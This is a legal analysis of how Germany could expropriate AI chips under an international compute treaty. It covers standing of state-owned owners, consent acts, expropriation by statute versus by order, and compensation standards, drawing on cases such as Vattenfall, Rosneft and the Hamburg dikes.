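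### Why Vattenfall could complain

State ownership does not always exclude a company from invoking the property guarantee. The Federal Constitutional Court admitted Vattenfall's complaint against the nuclear phase-out even though the company belonged to the Swedish state. However, the court found that German constitutional law alone gave no clear answer on whether such a company could complain.

Some of the usual reasons for barring state companies from invoking the property guarantee did not apply to Vattenfall. The Basic Law does not bind Sweden, its owner, so the company was not claiming rights that its owner had to guarantee. Vattenfall also had no public powers in Germany. And a foreign government that objects to a federal law cannot defend its interests through procedures within the German state, as a German city can.

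Other reasons still counted against Vattenfall. No private individuals owned it, and the court repeated that Article 14 protects "the property of private persons". Whether property qualifies depends on more than the owner's legal form.

EU law tipped the balance. By setting up a German subsidiary, the Swedish parent had used its freedom of establishment, the right of EU companies to do business in other member states. The EU treaty expressly gives this freedom to public bodies that operate for profit. The court doubted that merely denying a company fundamental rights would restrict the freedom of establishment, but three features of the case made it necessary to justify the denial:

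- Vattenfall had no other effective remedy, because the statute itself fixed the closing dates.
- The law forced it to close a power station early.
- Its private competitors could bring constitutional complaints, which put Vattenfall at a disadvantage.

The court found no public interest that could justify excluding Vattenfall. It also drew support from the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires an effective remedy for anyone with an arguable complaint about property.

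The Krümmel power station company was easier to admit as a complainant. Vattenfall and E.ON each owned half of it, so the court did not decide whether the state controlled it.

The exception may not apply to every surrender act. If the act itself transferred chips on a fixed date, a company owned by another EU state would be in much the same position as Vattenfall. If an authority issued individual orders instead, the company could go to the administrative courts, and the first of the three features would largely be absent. The company would still face a heavy loss and a disadvantage compared with private rivals, so a court might well protect it anyway. A drafter can avoid the question by stating that such companies receive compensation on the same terms as private ones.

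A company controlled by a Gulf state or China cannot rely on this reasoning, because EU freedom of establishment does not protect non-EU investors in the same way.

### How the Energy Security Act leaves some owners unpaid

German legislators have already used these distinctions to limit compensation. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, parliament expanded the Energy Security Act so that the government could take control of critical energy companies and, if necessary, expropriate them. Section 21 of the act, as it stood in June 2023, gives a compensation claim only to those who can invoke Article 14, whose right the expropriation impairs, and who suffer a financial loss (*EnSiG*, 2025).

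The first condition excludes companies under Russian state control without naming Russia. It also applies when the government transfers individual assets of a company under trusteeship, and when it expropriates movable goods needed to build gas pipelines. The pipeline rule is the nearest parallel to chips. Even for a temporary trusteeship, an owner can receive the settlement only if it can invoke Article 14 and requests it within a month of the trusteeship's end.

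The act exempts companies that belong entirely to German public bodies, or to those of another EU or European Economic Area state, from trusteeship and from expropriation of their shares. Suppose a city owns 60 percent of an energy company and private investors own the rest. The company is not exempt, because its owners are not exclusively public, but it cannot invoke Article 14 either, because the city holds the majority. If the government placed it under trusteeship and then transferred its equipment, the company would apparently have no claim under the act, and the private investors would bear part of the loss. A surrender act that copied both rules could also leave a partly municipal data centre without a claim.

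On 27 March 2023, experts strongly criticized the exclusion at a Bundestag committee hearing on an extension of the act. The Bundestag's *Zusammenstellung der Stellungnahmen zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2023) collects the experts' written statements. The Social Democrats, who led the government, had invited the two sharpest critics, Patrick Abel and Till Patrik Holterhus.

Abel warned that officials might treat the exclusion as decisive against Russian companies. Germany's investment treaties with more than a hundred states, including one signed with the Soviet Union in 1989, generally allow expropriation only with compensation. The act leaves treaty obligations unaffected, so the supposed exception for unprotected companies would seldom apply in practice. An official who overlooked this could expose Germany to arbitration claims worth billions.

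Holterhus went further, arguing that customary international law requires a state to compensate foreigners whom it expropriates, and that under Article 25 of the Basic Law this rule takes precedence over German statutes. He concluded that officials must disregard the exclusion wherever it conflicts with the rule, and that an order wrongly refusing payment is unlawful. He proposed new wording under which owners who cannot invoke Article 14 would receive compensation to the extent international law requires it.

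Neither critic thought that Germany must always pay in full. Both suggested reducing compensation, even to zero, if a company had contributed to the danger, for example by using its infrastructure to destabilise the German energy supply. *Entschädigungslose Enteignung russisch kontrollierter Energieinfrastruktur* ("Expropriation of Russian-controlled energy infrastructure without compensation"; Holterhus and Siebrecht, 2023) examines the question under constitutional, EU and international law. Contributory fault is a better basis for refusing payment than ownership, because it depends on what the company did. But it would rarely help a government that wanted to pay less for the chips it took, since most foreign owners would only have rented out computing power.

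Parliament passed the extension in 2023 and kept the exclusion. Drafters of a chip law would do better to adopt Holterhus's wording. US companies are the most likely foreign owners of AI chips in Germany, and the 1954 US-German friendship treaty also forbids taking their property without just compensation. So denying them compensation under the German statute would save little money, and it would probably start a dispute with the US government, whose cooperation any chip treaty would need.

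### Who may sue, and who benefits if the act is void

An owner without fundamental rights can still go to court. The leading case is *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns* (2023), in which the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, BVerwG) ruled on the trusteeship over two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. The government argued that the plaintiffs, companies in Moscow and Luxembourg, could not sue because the Russian state controlled them.

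The court rejected this argument without deciding whether the plaintiffs had fundamental rights. German company law gave them voting rights in their subsidiaries, and the trusteeship took those rights away for six months. The Energy Security Act allowed this only under strict conditions that also protected the shareholders. This was enough to let them sue, because anyone with legal capacity can resist an unlawful interference with their rights, whether they are German or foreign, private or state-controlled. The plaintiffs then lost on the merits.

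The judgment left many questions of constitutional, EU and international law open, according to Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023) ("Rosneft at an end?"). Rosneft has since challenged another trusteeship decree, issued on 27 February 2026, according to osna.fm's *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery*.

On the same reasoning, a US company or a public university could challenge an order to deliver its chips, because it owns them under the Civil Code. It could certainly argue that the authority had misread the surrender act. It is less clear whether it could also object that the act lacks a compensation rule. The government would say that the linking clause exists only for owners whom Article 14 protects. But an order needs a valid statute whoever receives it, and in the Rosneft case the judges examined whether the trusteeship power complied with Article 14 even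 though they had left open whether the plaintiffs were themselves protected. An administrative court could therefore probably refer the act to the Constitutional Court in a case brought by an unprotected owner. The only thing that owner could not do is file a constitutional complaint based on Article 14.

Suppose a small German company with 40 H100s files the first constitutional complaint, and the Constitutional Court voids the act because it contains no rule on compensation. The ruling has the force of a statute and applies to everyone. The state then cannot enforce the act against the university or the US company either, even though neither could have filed the complaint.

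Omitting compensation altogether can invalidate the whole act, but compensating protected owners and refusing only foreign state companies probably would not. The German company would have its compensation rule and no grounds for complaint, and the excluded owners have no right under Article 14 to which the linking clause could attach. If the exclusion breaches international law, courts would probably disregard it and leave the power to take chips intact. The BVerwG took a similar view of the trusteeship rules.

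### Lessors, lenders and customers

The company running the chips might not own them. Article 14 covers possession and use as well as ownership, so several people can hold protected rights in the same server.

If a cloud provider leases its hardware, the leasing company owns the chips and the provider has possession and the right to use them until the lease ends, so an expropriation takes something from both. The leasing company should receive the value of the chips, minus any part that belongs to the provider under the lease. Finance leases often make the customer bear the risk of losing the equipment. Unless the act deals with this, the leasing company could collect compensation from the state and still demand instalments from a provider that no longer has the chips.

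Secured loans also complicate the question of who should be compensated. A German borrower cannot easily pledge machines that it needs every day, since a pledge normally requires handing them over. Instead, it transfers title to the bank as security and keeps using them (Sicherungsübereignung). The bank then legally owns the chips, but its economic interest is limited to the unpaid loan. Suppose 40 H100s are worth $1.2 million and the company still owes $900,000. A rule that paid the full value to "the owner" would give the bank $300,000 too much. The act should pay the bank up to the secured debt and the company the rest. The same split should apply when a supplier retains title until the buyer has paid.

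Copying the exclusion from the Energy Security Act could have an absurd result. German savings banks are usually public-law institutions, so they cannot invoke Article 14. If a savings bank held title to the chips as security, officials might conclude that no compensation was due, even though a private company had paid for the chips and would bear the loss. The company could reply that it has protected rights of its own, including possession and the right to recover title once it has repaid the loan, but the act should not make it litigate that point.

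Customers who have bought computing time are usually in the weakest position. A research company with a one-year capacity contract has a claim against its provider that can count as constitutional property. But the surrender order applies to the provider's chips and does not formally change the claim, even if the provider can no longer perform. The customer may be able to recover its prepayment from the provider, but Article 14 does not normally protect the business it hoped to do with the computing time. A customer with exclusive control of particular machines would have a better argument, because its contract resembles a lease.

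The gas industry raised a comparable problem at the 2023 hearing. Traders responsible for balancing supply hold their gas only "virtually", and the energy association BDEW could not say in general who would own the quantities the state might seize. BDEW therefore asked parliament to strengthen the act's hardship provision, which covers losses outside the expropriation rules. A surrender act could offer customers similar relief, perhaps limited to prepayments they cannot recover from an insolvent provider. The Basic Law probably does not require such relief, but without it a start-up could lose a year's budget because its provider had to surrender the chips.

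## Taking chips by treaty consent act, by statute or by individual order

A chip treaty would bind Germany but not the companies and universities that own the chips, so Germany would still need a law that binds those owners. Parliament could try to bind them in the statute that approves the treaty. It could also pass a surrender act that either transfers the chips directly or lets an authority order each owner to deliver them. The choice affects how quickly the chips are transferred and which court an owner can turn to.

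### When a treaty binds owners directly

Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires parliament to approve, by federal statute, treaties that regulate Germany's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation. This consent act (Zustimmungsgesetz) is usually very short, with one article approving the treaty, whose text is annexed, and another dealing with entry into force. Members of the Bundestag can accept or reject the treaty but cannot amend it.

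The consent act allows the Federal President to ratify the treaty and gives its text the force of a federal statute inside Germany. A provision binds companies and other private persons directly only if it addresses them and is precise enough for an authority or court to apply without further legislation. The central duty in MIRI's drafts, to gather covered clusters in declared facilities, falls on states and does not specify which German authority would act or what an owner would have to do. Consenting to such a treaty would therefore oblige Germany to collect the chips without giving any official the power to do so.

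Owners would have little chance of challenging a consent act of this kind. In its *Ostverträge* decision (1975), the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed several complaints against the consent acts for Germany's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland as inadmissible. The complainants had relied on Article 14, among other rights, but the treaties were political and imposed no direct duties on individuals. A chip company's complaint would probably also be inadmissible, so the company would have to wait and challenge the surrender act.

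A treaty could also forbid any person to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility, and a German court might apply that provision directly. If the treaty let the supervising body give orders to German companies, parliament would also have to transfer sovereign powers to that body under Article 24 of the Basic Law.

### German property in Switzerland

The leading case on property and consent acts arose from the Second World War. Switzerland froze German assets in February 1945. In 1946 it promised the United States, Britain and France that it would liquidate the assets of Germans living in Germany, but it sold only a few of them because compensation remained unsettled. In August 1952 the Federal Republic agreed to pay 121.5 million Swiss francs for the assets' release. Owners generally had to contribute a third of the value of what they got back, but assets worth up to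 10,000 francs were exempt.

Owners who did not pay lost their property. Switzerland sold it and passed the proceeds to the German government, which had to hold the full equivalent in German currency for the owner, according to the German text of the Bundesverfassungsgericht (1957) order. The government paid out this money, then charged the owners a levy to help share the burdens of the war. Where the ordinary levy did not apply, a substitute levy took a third. Many owners would therefore have lost about a third of the value whichever option they chose.

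In *German assets in Switzerland* (1957), the Federal Constitutional Court held that a consent act, the statute approving a treaty, can infringe fundamental rights, either by making treaty provisions binding on citizens or by creating duties of its own. A retired tax inspector had paid 3,786.90 francs to keep his small house in Switzerland, then lodged a constitutional complaint against the agreement and its consent act. The Court rejected the government's argument that approving a treaty was an act of foreign policy that no court could review.

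The inspector would normally have had to wait for an official decision and challenge that. The Constitutional Court let him challenge the consent act directly because Swiss authorities made the decisions in this case, and German courts cannot review them. A chip owner could make the same argument if the treaty left the taking to foreign officials, for example after a German cluster had been moved into custody abroad.

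The inspector still lost. The court compared the owners' position before and after the agreement, and found that they had already faced a real danger of liquidation. It doubted whether Germany had any part in the taking, and whether the liquidation was an expropriation under Article 14. Even if it was, the court thought Germany had met the requirements for one. The agreement served the public good, and the sale proceeds were fair compensation because the Swiss procedure guarded against undervaluation. The court regarded the levy as a separate contribution to the costs of the war, so it did not count as a cut in compensation.

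This reasoning would help a German government little with chips. *Anmerkung* (1957), a commentary published with the order, concluded that Germany owes compensation for a foreign taking only to the extent that its own conduct makes the owners worse off. The owners of Swiss houses were already in danger before Germany negotiated, whereas chip owners would have faced no comparable threat before the treaty. Their loss would follow from Germany's decision to join.

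The commentary also pointed out that owners could dispute the valuation only before Swiss bodies, although Article 14(3) sends disputes over the amount to the ordinary German courts. It predicted that the court's tolerance on this point would matter as states transferred more powers to international institutions. Relying on that tolerance to let an international panel make the final decision on chip prices would be risky, because the Swiss case dealt with the aftermath of the war, and in *Act on Reparation of War Losses* (1976) the court held that Article 14 does not apply to laws dealing with extraordinary problems from before the Federal Republic was founded.

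### Could a consent act satisfy the linking clause?

The 1952 agreement stated what owners would receive if Switzerland sold their property, and the consent act of 1953 added its own sections on levies. A consent act can therefore contain detailed rules for owners. Because the act also gives the treaty the force of a statute, a sufficiently precise payment rule in the treaty should be able to satisfy the linking clause. The court did not discuss the clause separately in 1957, so this reading is an inference from the result.

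If the treaty does not provide for payment and the consent act merely approves the treaty, neither contains a compensation rule. This is not a constitutional problem as long as the treaty only obliges Germany to act, because the consent act then expropriates nobody. But if a treaty provision transferred chips directly, the consent act would be an expropriation statute without a compensation rule. It would be unconstitutional even if the government's explanatory notes promised payment.

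Parliament could fill the gap by adding a compensation section to the consent act, but this would tie the treaty's approval to a rule that owners are likely to challenge. The Constitutional Court pointed out in 1957 that a treaty can remain binding under international law even if the consent act breaches the constitution. Germany would then still have to fulfil its obligations to its treaty partners, and might also have to remove the unconstitutional situation at home as far as possible. Parliament could correct compensation rules in a separate surrender act without reopening the treaty.

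A consent act does have the procedural advantage that the Constitutional Court can review it as soon as parliament has passed it, even before promulgation. Early review is meant to keep Germany from ratifying a treaty it cannot lawfully carry out. It is harder for private parties to get a consent act reviewed. The court's press release *Erfolglose Verfassungsbeschwerden gegen die Aufhebung eines Schiedsspruches* (2024) reports that it declined to hear a Dutch insurance group's complaint against the consent act for an agreement ending investment treaties between EU states.

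### Expropriation by statute

Parliament could write into the surrender act that all covered chips become federal property on a set date. Article 14(3) expressly permits expropriation directly by statute, but the Constitutional Court allowed it only in narrowly limited cases in its 1968 ruling on the Hamburg dikes.

The court's main concern was legal protection. Article 19(4) guarantees that an owner who receives an official order can have an administrative court examine the facts and the law. That guarantee does not cover acts of parliament, so an owner who loses property by statute can turn only to the Constitutional Court, which is not equipped to investigate facts as a court of first instance does. The court also feared that such statutes would often create situations that are hard to undo. It read the Basic Law to mean that one body normally writes the expropriation statute and another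 applies it.

The judges did not think that a constitutional complaint made up for the missing lawsuit, partly because the complaint did not yet exist when the Parliamentary Council wrote the Basic Law. They also considered why Article 14 mentions expropriation by statute. Courts under the Weimar constitution had recognised this form of expropriation so that owners could claim compensation when parliament took their property. The aim was to protect owners, and the drafters did not mean to give parliament a general power to do the administration's work.

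Hamburg nevertheless qualified as an exception. After the 1962 flood the city had to build a complete dike system at once, and individual expropriations would have delayed the work considerably. The dikes determined which plots were affected, and the land register and an annex to the act listed them. The act also softened the effects by letting owners use their land until flood protection required otherwise and get it back if the dike was no longer needed.

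A government would find it harder to justify this method for chips. Expropriating land involves plans, surveys and entries in a register, whereas an authority could send a standard delivery order to several hundred chip owners within weeks. No public register lists Germany's AI chips, and whether a cluster is covered can depend on how its owner has connected the machines. If the act itself transferred "all covered chips", nobody could be certain which chips had changed owner. Parliament would first have to require registration, and by the time the register was complete, the authority could probably issue individual orders.

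The court also said that taking full ownership is justified only for a lasting project. If Germany needed the chips for two years of supervised research, it might have to use a compulsory lease instead. In Hamburg the court let the city take some dikes that it would soon no longer need, but only because there had been no time to separate them out in advance.

In a later case, speed alone was enough to justify expropriation by statute. In 1993 parliament passed a statute approving a railway bypass south of Stendal, on the new fast line between Hanover and Berlin. The bill was a response to the very poor condition of transport routes in eastern Germany after decades of neglect, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr* (1993). The statute replaced the usual planning decision by an authority and provided for compulsory purchase of the land. Arnold,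 in *The German Constitutional Court and Its Jurisprudence in 1996*, writes that the normal procedure could have delayed the project by up to a year.

The state of Hesse asked the Constitutional Court to review the statute, arguing that parliament had taken over the administration's job and deprived owners of effective legal protection. The court dismissed the application in 1996. It held that planning belongs exclusively to neither parliament nor the administration, and that parliament may take such a decision itself if it has good reasons. The court accepted the rapid rebuilding of transport in the east as a good reason, and found that the expected delay also justified the expropriation. According to Arnold, the court required parliament to hear the affected owners and municipalities, and checked only whether parliament had weighed the relevant interests sensibly.

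Delaying a railway by up to a year is much less serious than leaving a city exposed to the next flood, so the exception seems to have widened. A government facing a treaty deadline could cite the Stendal decision, but it would still have to show that individual orders would take too long. It would also have to hear the owners, some of whom it might not yet be able to identify.

### Expropriation by order

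Expropriation by order is the normal method and would suit chips best in most cases. The surrender act would set the rules, an ordinance would supply technical detail, and an authority would apply both to a particular owner. Article 80(1) of the Basic Law requires parliament to determine the content, purpose and scope of any power to issue ordinances.

| Matter | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the taking and the kind of facility that may receive the chips | Surrender act |
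| Size of cluster above which owners must surrender chips | Surrender act |
| Type of compensation and valuation standard | Surrender act |
| List of chip models with their value in H100-equivalents | Ordinance, following a formula in the act |
| Delivery sites, packing and deletion of data | Ordinance |
| Named owner, serial numbers and delivery date | Individual order |

How precisely the act must describe its purpose depends on whether the taking achieves that purpose by itself. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016) explained in its decision on a chemical pipeline that this is rarely the case. Usually the state needs the property for a project such as a road, and parliament must then name the kind of project, though not each individual one. An act that takes chips for public research should therefore specify the type of computing centre that may receive them.

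The threshold is more difficult, because the treaty body could lower it at short notice. An ordinance that adopted every change would let the ministry decide who loses property. The act could instead allow the ministry to lower the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to no less than eight, and only after the treaty body had done so. Parliament would then know the largest group of owners it might expropriate. This arrangement keeps the main decision with parliament, but no court has approved it for an expropriation.

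An owner's challenge would normally suspend the order, but federal law allows a statute to rule this out, so the authority need not justify immediate enforcement in each case. The owner can then apply urgently to a court to restore the suspension. A court that seriously doubts the act's constitutionality can grant this temporary protection without first referring the act to the Constitutional Court.

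These rules must leave enough time for a real review. In its 2013 judgment on the Garzweiler mine, the Constitutional Court held that owners must be able to go to court before earlier decisions or actual work on the project make an open-minded review unrealistic. The authority had expropriated an environmental association's plot in 2005, more than seven years after approving the framework plan for the mine. The court found that the expropriation decision and the judgments upholding it violated the association's property right and its right to effective legal protection.

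The act should treat removing chips differently from destroying them. An authority can return a server it has stored in a warehouse, so it can reasonably enforce removal at once. It should not shred the server until the deadline for an urgent court application has passed or the court has rejected it.

### Possession first, price later

German law already has procedures for taking possession of property before anyone has settled the price. Section 18f of the Federal Highways Act lets a road builder take early possession of land if work must start immediately and the owner refuses to hand it over. The authority must hold a hearing within six weeks of the application and deliver its decision within two weeks of the hearing. Possession should pass within another two weeks, so the whole procedure should take no more than ten weeks. A legal challenge does not suspend it.

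If the condition of the land matters, the authority must record it before the hearing. A surrender act could require the same record for chips, including their model, serial number, age and any faults. Otherwise the owner and the state could end up arguing about the chips' value once nobody can inspect them in their original state.

The Federal Building Code provides a model for payment. At a party's request, the authority can decide on the transfer of ownership first and set the final compensation later, but it must then order an advance payment equal to the expected compensation. Under such a rule, a company that had to surrender 40 H100s would receive the expected amount on handing them over, and could sue for more in the civil courts while the state used the chips.

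The Basic Law does not require the state to pay before it takes property. In Hamburg the land became public property when the act came into force, and the authority fixed the compensation afterwards if it could not agree on a sum with the owner. An advance payment is still sensible, because a small company that loses its only cluster may not survive a long lawsuit. The advance could also help the government defend immediate enforcement as proportionate.

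Different courts decide on the taking and on the amount of compensation, so the authority should issue a separate decision on each, with its own deadline for a challenge. A dispute over compensation alone would then not delay removal of the chips.

This separation has limits. An owner who challenges the statutory valuation standard itself can also get the power to take the chips struck down. If the act orders destruction without expropriation, the authority may, under the 1999 villa ruling, postpone setting the exact sum of a settlement but not deciding whether the owner will receive one.

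### When a private data centre receives the chips

The government might want a private operator to run the surrendered chips, since large cloud companies already have suitable buildings and staff. The Basic Law allows expropriation for a private beneficiary, but the statute must be more detailed. In 1987 the Constitutional Court ruled against the use of land reallocation to help Daimler-Benz build a test track at Boxberg, because the Federal Building Act did not permit expropriation to create jobs or improve the regional economy. The court accepted that a company's business could serve the public good indirectly, but only under a statute that regulates the purpose, conditions and safeguards.

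The Garzweiler judgment and the pipeline decision develop these requirements. When property goes to a private company, the act must ensure that the company keeps using it for the public aim, because the state cannot simply trust the company to do so. The less the company's ordinary business serves the public, the more detailed the rules must be. The state must also decide for itself which property to take.

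The 2006 North Rhine-Westphalia statute in the pipeline case is an example of such rules. It allowed expropriation for a pipeline carrying carbon monoxide between two chemical parks. The company first had to seriously try to buy the land, or a right to use it, on reasonable terms, and had to show that it would use the land for the pipeline within a reasonable time. The authority could not take full ownership if a right of use was enough. Former owners could ask for their land back if the pipeline closed permanently.

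The higher administrative court thought that these rules were too vague and did not bind the company closely enough. In 2016 the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected its referral as inadmissible because the lower court had not given sufficient reasons. It made clear that the lower court had demanded too much of the statute, particularly of its description of the public purpose, but it did not formally uphold the statute. It noted that the pipeline would usually burden the land only fairly lightly and would benefit many companies in the region.

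A transfer of chips to a cloud company would be harder to defend, because the owner would lose the whole asset and the operator might gain an advantage over competitors. The surrender act should define which computing work the operator may do, let an authority inspect and intervene, and prohibit resale. Officials would have to choose the chips so that the operator could not pick the newest ones. The act should also specify when former owners can reclaim their chips, although after a few years many might prefer to keep the compensation.

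The Federation could avoid some of these problems by taking ownership itself and paying a private company to run the chips. The state would then be the beneficiary. But if the contract let the company sell the computing time for its own profit, a court could still apply the stricter rules.

### Which route fits which deadline

The 120 days in the treaty drafts are enough for expropriation by order only if the preparations are complete. Parliament should pass the surrender act together with the consent act, and Germany should not ratify the treaty until both are ready to enter into force. The authority could use the first 30 days to register clusters and offer to buy them. A procedure modelled on the Federal Highways Act would take up to another 70 days, leaving at least 20 for transport and installation. If Germany drafted the surrender act only after ratifying the treaty, it would probably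 miss the deadline.

| Treaty deadline | Suitable route |
|---|---|
| 120 days | Individual orders with immediate enforcement and an advance payment |
| Up to two years for the smallest clusters | Purchase offers first, then individual orders for owners who refuse |
| Emergency cut in the threshold, which lapses after 30 days unless confirmed | A temporary ban on selling or using the newly covered clusters; orders only after confirmation |
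| A few days | Expropriation by statute, if a register already identifies the chips |

If the government had two years, it could hardly justify expropriation by statute, and it could let owners finish their work or negotiate a sale. Thirty days would be too short for a fair expropriation procedure, and the state might have to return the chips if the treaty body did not confirm the new threshold. A temporary ban on use or sale avoids these problems because the owners keep ownership of the chips.

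Expropriation by statute makes the most sense if Germany must secure registered chips within days and cannot serve individual orders in time. Even then, parliament could first ban owners from moving or selling the chips, and authorities could serve the orders afterwards. The government would have to explain why such a ban was not enough. It could, for example, point to evidence that owners were about to smuggle chips out of the country.

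## How much compensation the Basic Law requires

If a surrender act expropriates chip owners, its drafter has to decide how much they receive. Article 14(3) requires a fair balance of interests but sets no figure or percentage. The Federal Constitutional Court explained this standard in its 1968 ruling on the Hamburg dikes.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht began its analysis with the Weimar constitution, which promised owners "appropriate" compensation. The Reichsgericht took this to mean full compensation, though not damages, and refused to reduce the sum for the public good. The Basic Law replaced "appropriate" with a duty to balance the public interest against the interests of those affected. The public interest can therefore lower the amount, but it cannot be the only consideration.

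Parliament may award full value or less, depending on the circumstances. It may, and sometimes must, consider what is unusual about the property and the time of the taking. The court expressly rejected the view that owners must always receive the full equivalent of what they lose. It did not say how far below market value parliament may go.

### Type and extent

The "type" of compensation is usually money, but it can be anything of value. Under the Federal Building Code, for example, owners who depend on land for their livelihood can apply for suitable replacement land. A surrender act could offer permitted hardware or computing time in a public facility. Computing time would be of little use to a company that must keep its data on its own premises, so the act should probably let owners choose money instead.

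The statute can fix the "extent" of compensation without naming a sum in euros, as long as officials can work one out from it. "Market value on the day of transfer" is enough. "Appropriate compensation" is much weaker, because the official must first decide what to measure. The Hamburg statute used that phrase for owners who lost their land only temporarily, and the court did not object, but this was a side provision, and the main compensation rule was far more exact.

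### One mark per square metre

The Hamburg act of April 1964 converted about 500 hectares of dike land into public property. Private owners held about 212 hectares, the city 207 and the dike associations 48. Ownership of the rest was unclear.

Private owners in the old Hamburg territory had only "dike ownership", a right to use the land as far as dike law allowed. In the districts that Hamburg had taken over from Prussia in 1937, most had ordinary ownership, though dike law restricted it heavily. The act fixed compensation at 1 Deutschmark per square metre for ordinary ownership and 0.75 for dike ownership. At these rates, all 212 hectares would have cost between 1.6 and 2.1 million marks. Owners who had lawfully used their land for more than growing grass could apply for its market value instead.

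The owners first objected to the flat rate itself, arguing that a fair balance requires a separate valuation of each plot and that a price fixed by statute left the courts nothing to decide. The court agreed that individual valuation is normally necessary, because plots differ in quality and use. But the plots covered by the flat rate all served flood protection, were subject to the same restrictions and yielded only grass. Where the factors that determine value hardly differ, parliament may set the price in the statute. A judge can then check only whether the authority correctly multiplied the area by the rate, and the court considered this sufficient.

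The owners also thought the rates far too low. They pointed out that the city's finance authorities had paid more for dike land, even where it was usable only as grassland. The court did not consider these isolated purchases decisive. The land's economic value lay almost entirely in the grass, which the owners admitted mattered only in times of crisis. Many saw cutting it as a tiresome part of maintaining the dike. Those who wanted the grass could continue to use it.

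Some owners argued that their land was suitable for building. The court replied that land on which the law forbids building cannot be valued as building land, and that dike regulations of 1862 and 1889 had largely prohibited building there. If building was allowed on a particular plot, its owner could probably claim market value. The court also accepted the lower rate for dike ownership because dike ownership was the weaker right. It did not separately answer the complaint that the rates did not reflect what earlier owners had spent on building the dikes.

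The ruling therefore supports flat rates more strongly than low ones. The court said clearly that compensation may fall below market value, but the owners in that case lost little and could carry on much as before. A company that hands over its only AI cluster loses both a valuable asset and the use of it. A government paying such a company half the market value could quote the court's general statement, but the facts of the case would give it little support.

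### Why statutes usually pay market value

The Federal Building Code defines market value as the price a property would fetch in an ordinary sale on the valuation date, given its legal position and actual condition. The definition excludes unusual or personal circumstances, such as an owner's attachment to a house or urgent need for cash.

The main reason for a drafter to choose market value is that it is legally safe. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1968 that compensation at market value satisfies the balancing requirement in every case. Parliament would have to justify a lower rate, which would save part of the price but put the whole programme at risk.

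Market value also lets owners replace what they have lost, if a replacement is for sale. The Federal Court of Justice has long described the purpose of compensation as enabling the owner to buy something of the same kind and quality. An owner who receives less than market value pays more towards the public project than other taxpayers, only because they owned what the state needed. That may be fair in some cases, but the government has to explain why it is.

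### Arguments for paying less

**Little effort by the owner.** The constitution protects property partly to protect what people have gained through their own work and spending. In the nuclear case, the court refused to treat operating licences as property partly because the companies had done little to earn them. By analogy, parliament could exclude from compensation a rise in value to which the owner contributed nothing. Most chip owners paid full price for their hardware, so this argument would not justify reducing compensation generally. It might apply to a sudden jump in prices after the treaty, because the owner would be profiting from the shortage that the state was trying to manage.

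If a public grant paid for 40 percent of a cluster, full compensation would make taxpayers pay for that share twice. Parliament could reasonably deduct the grant, perhaps deducting less for older chips. If the terms of the grant already require repayment, the act must not deduct it again. General support for an industry, such as tax relief or public research, is a much weaker reason for a deduction, because nobody can say how much of it went into a particular chip.

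A thing that is dangerous or illegal to use sells for less, so compensation based on market value is often already reduced. The difficulty is deciding which restrictions should count in the valuation. If parliament banned the use of large clusters in March and took the chips in June at their value after the ban, the owner would receive little more than the scrap price, even though the state itself had caused the loss in value.

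Hamburg could rely on the low value of its dikes because the restrictions on them were generations old. But the Federal Building Code requires authorities to ignore changes in value caused by an impending expropriation. A surrender act should contain the same rule. Without it, a court might well conclude that the ban and the taking were a single measure and that the compensation was unfair.

Reducing compensation because of a danger is easier to defend if the owner helped to cause that danger. Several compensation rules in the Energy Security Act refer to section 254 of the Civil Code, which reduces a claim if the claimant was partly at fault. An authority could apply that rule to a developer that had secretly run banned training, but could hardly apply it to a hospital that owned the same kind of chips.

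### Formulas for oil, gas and equipment

Most German expropriation law deals with land, but the Energy Security Act covers things closer to chips. Parliament expanded it in 2022 and 2023. The table follows the June 2023 version in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* (1974). Several of these provisions exclude some owners from payment because those owners cannot invoke Article 14.

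| What the state takes | Measure of compensation | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, gas, electricity and other energy goods (section 11) | Cost of purchase or production ("Erwerbs- oder Produktionskosten") plus financing | The beneficiary; if there is none, the Federation or a federal state |
| Equipment for supplying electricity and gas (section 11) | Market value ("Verkehrswert") | As above |
| Gas in storage (section 11a) | Average purchase price, weighted by volume, plus financing and storage | The Federation |
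| Assets of a company under trusteeship (section 17b) | Market value, less anything the company receives for them | The Federation |
| Shares in energy companies (section 21) | Market value, based on a valuation of the company | The beneficiary if it agreed to the taking in advance; otherwise the Federation |
| Movable goods for gas pipelines (section 23a) | Market value | As for shares |

The rule for fuels departs furthest from market value. Suppose a trader bought gas at €30 per megawatt-hour and the state takes it when the price has reached €200. The trader receives €30 per megawatt-hour plus financing costs. If the gas comes from a stock whose separate purchases cannot be told apart, the authority uses the stock's weighted average purchase price. For a stock of 100 megawatt-hours bought at €20 and 300 bought at €40, this is €35.

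The formula keeps the state from paying crisis prices. It also protects the trader from an actual loss on the purchase, which makes the formula easier to defend as a fair balance. But a trader who bought at €200 just before prices fell to €30 would still receive €200. Chips usually lose value as newer models appear, so compensation based on their original cost would often be too generous.

Parliament allowed an exception for fuels. The authority must use market value if the balance of interests in a particular case requires it despite the overriding public interest in secure energy supplies. This may apply, for instance, when the owner bought the goods so long ago that their purchase price would be an unfair measure. The exception protects owners in extreme cases, but it also lets officials choose between two standards, a choice the 1968 ruling reserves to parliament. The rule is probably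 specific enough, because the act names both standards and gives an example of when to switch. A surrender act would be safer with a fixed rule, such as market value for every chip more than a year old.

The trusteeship provision shows how parliament can prevent a company from being paid twice for the same assets. The state may order the transfer of a company's assets to a buyer, who may pay something for them. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes und des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2023) only required the authority to take this price into account. The final act required it to deduct the price and any other financial advantage to the company from the compensation. If assets worth €10 million sell for €6 million, the Federation owes the remaining €4 million.

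The explanatory notes to that bill apply the linking clause almost word by word. They identify payment in money as the "type" of compensation and market value as its "extent". An authority can establish the value through competitive bidding before the transfer or through an expert report. For standard chips, checking recent sales of the same model would usually be quicker than either.

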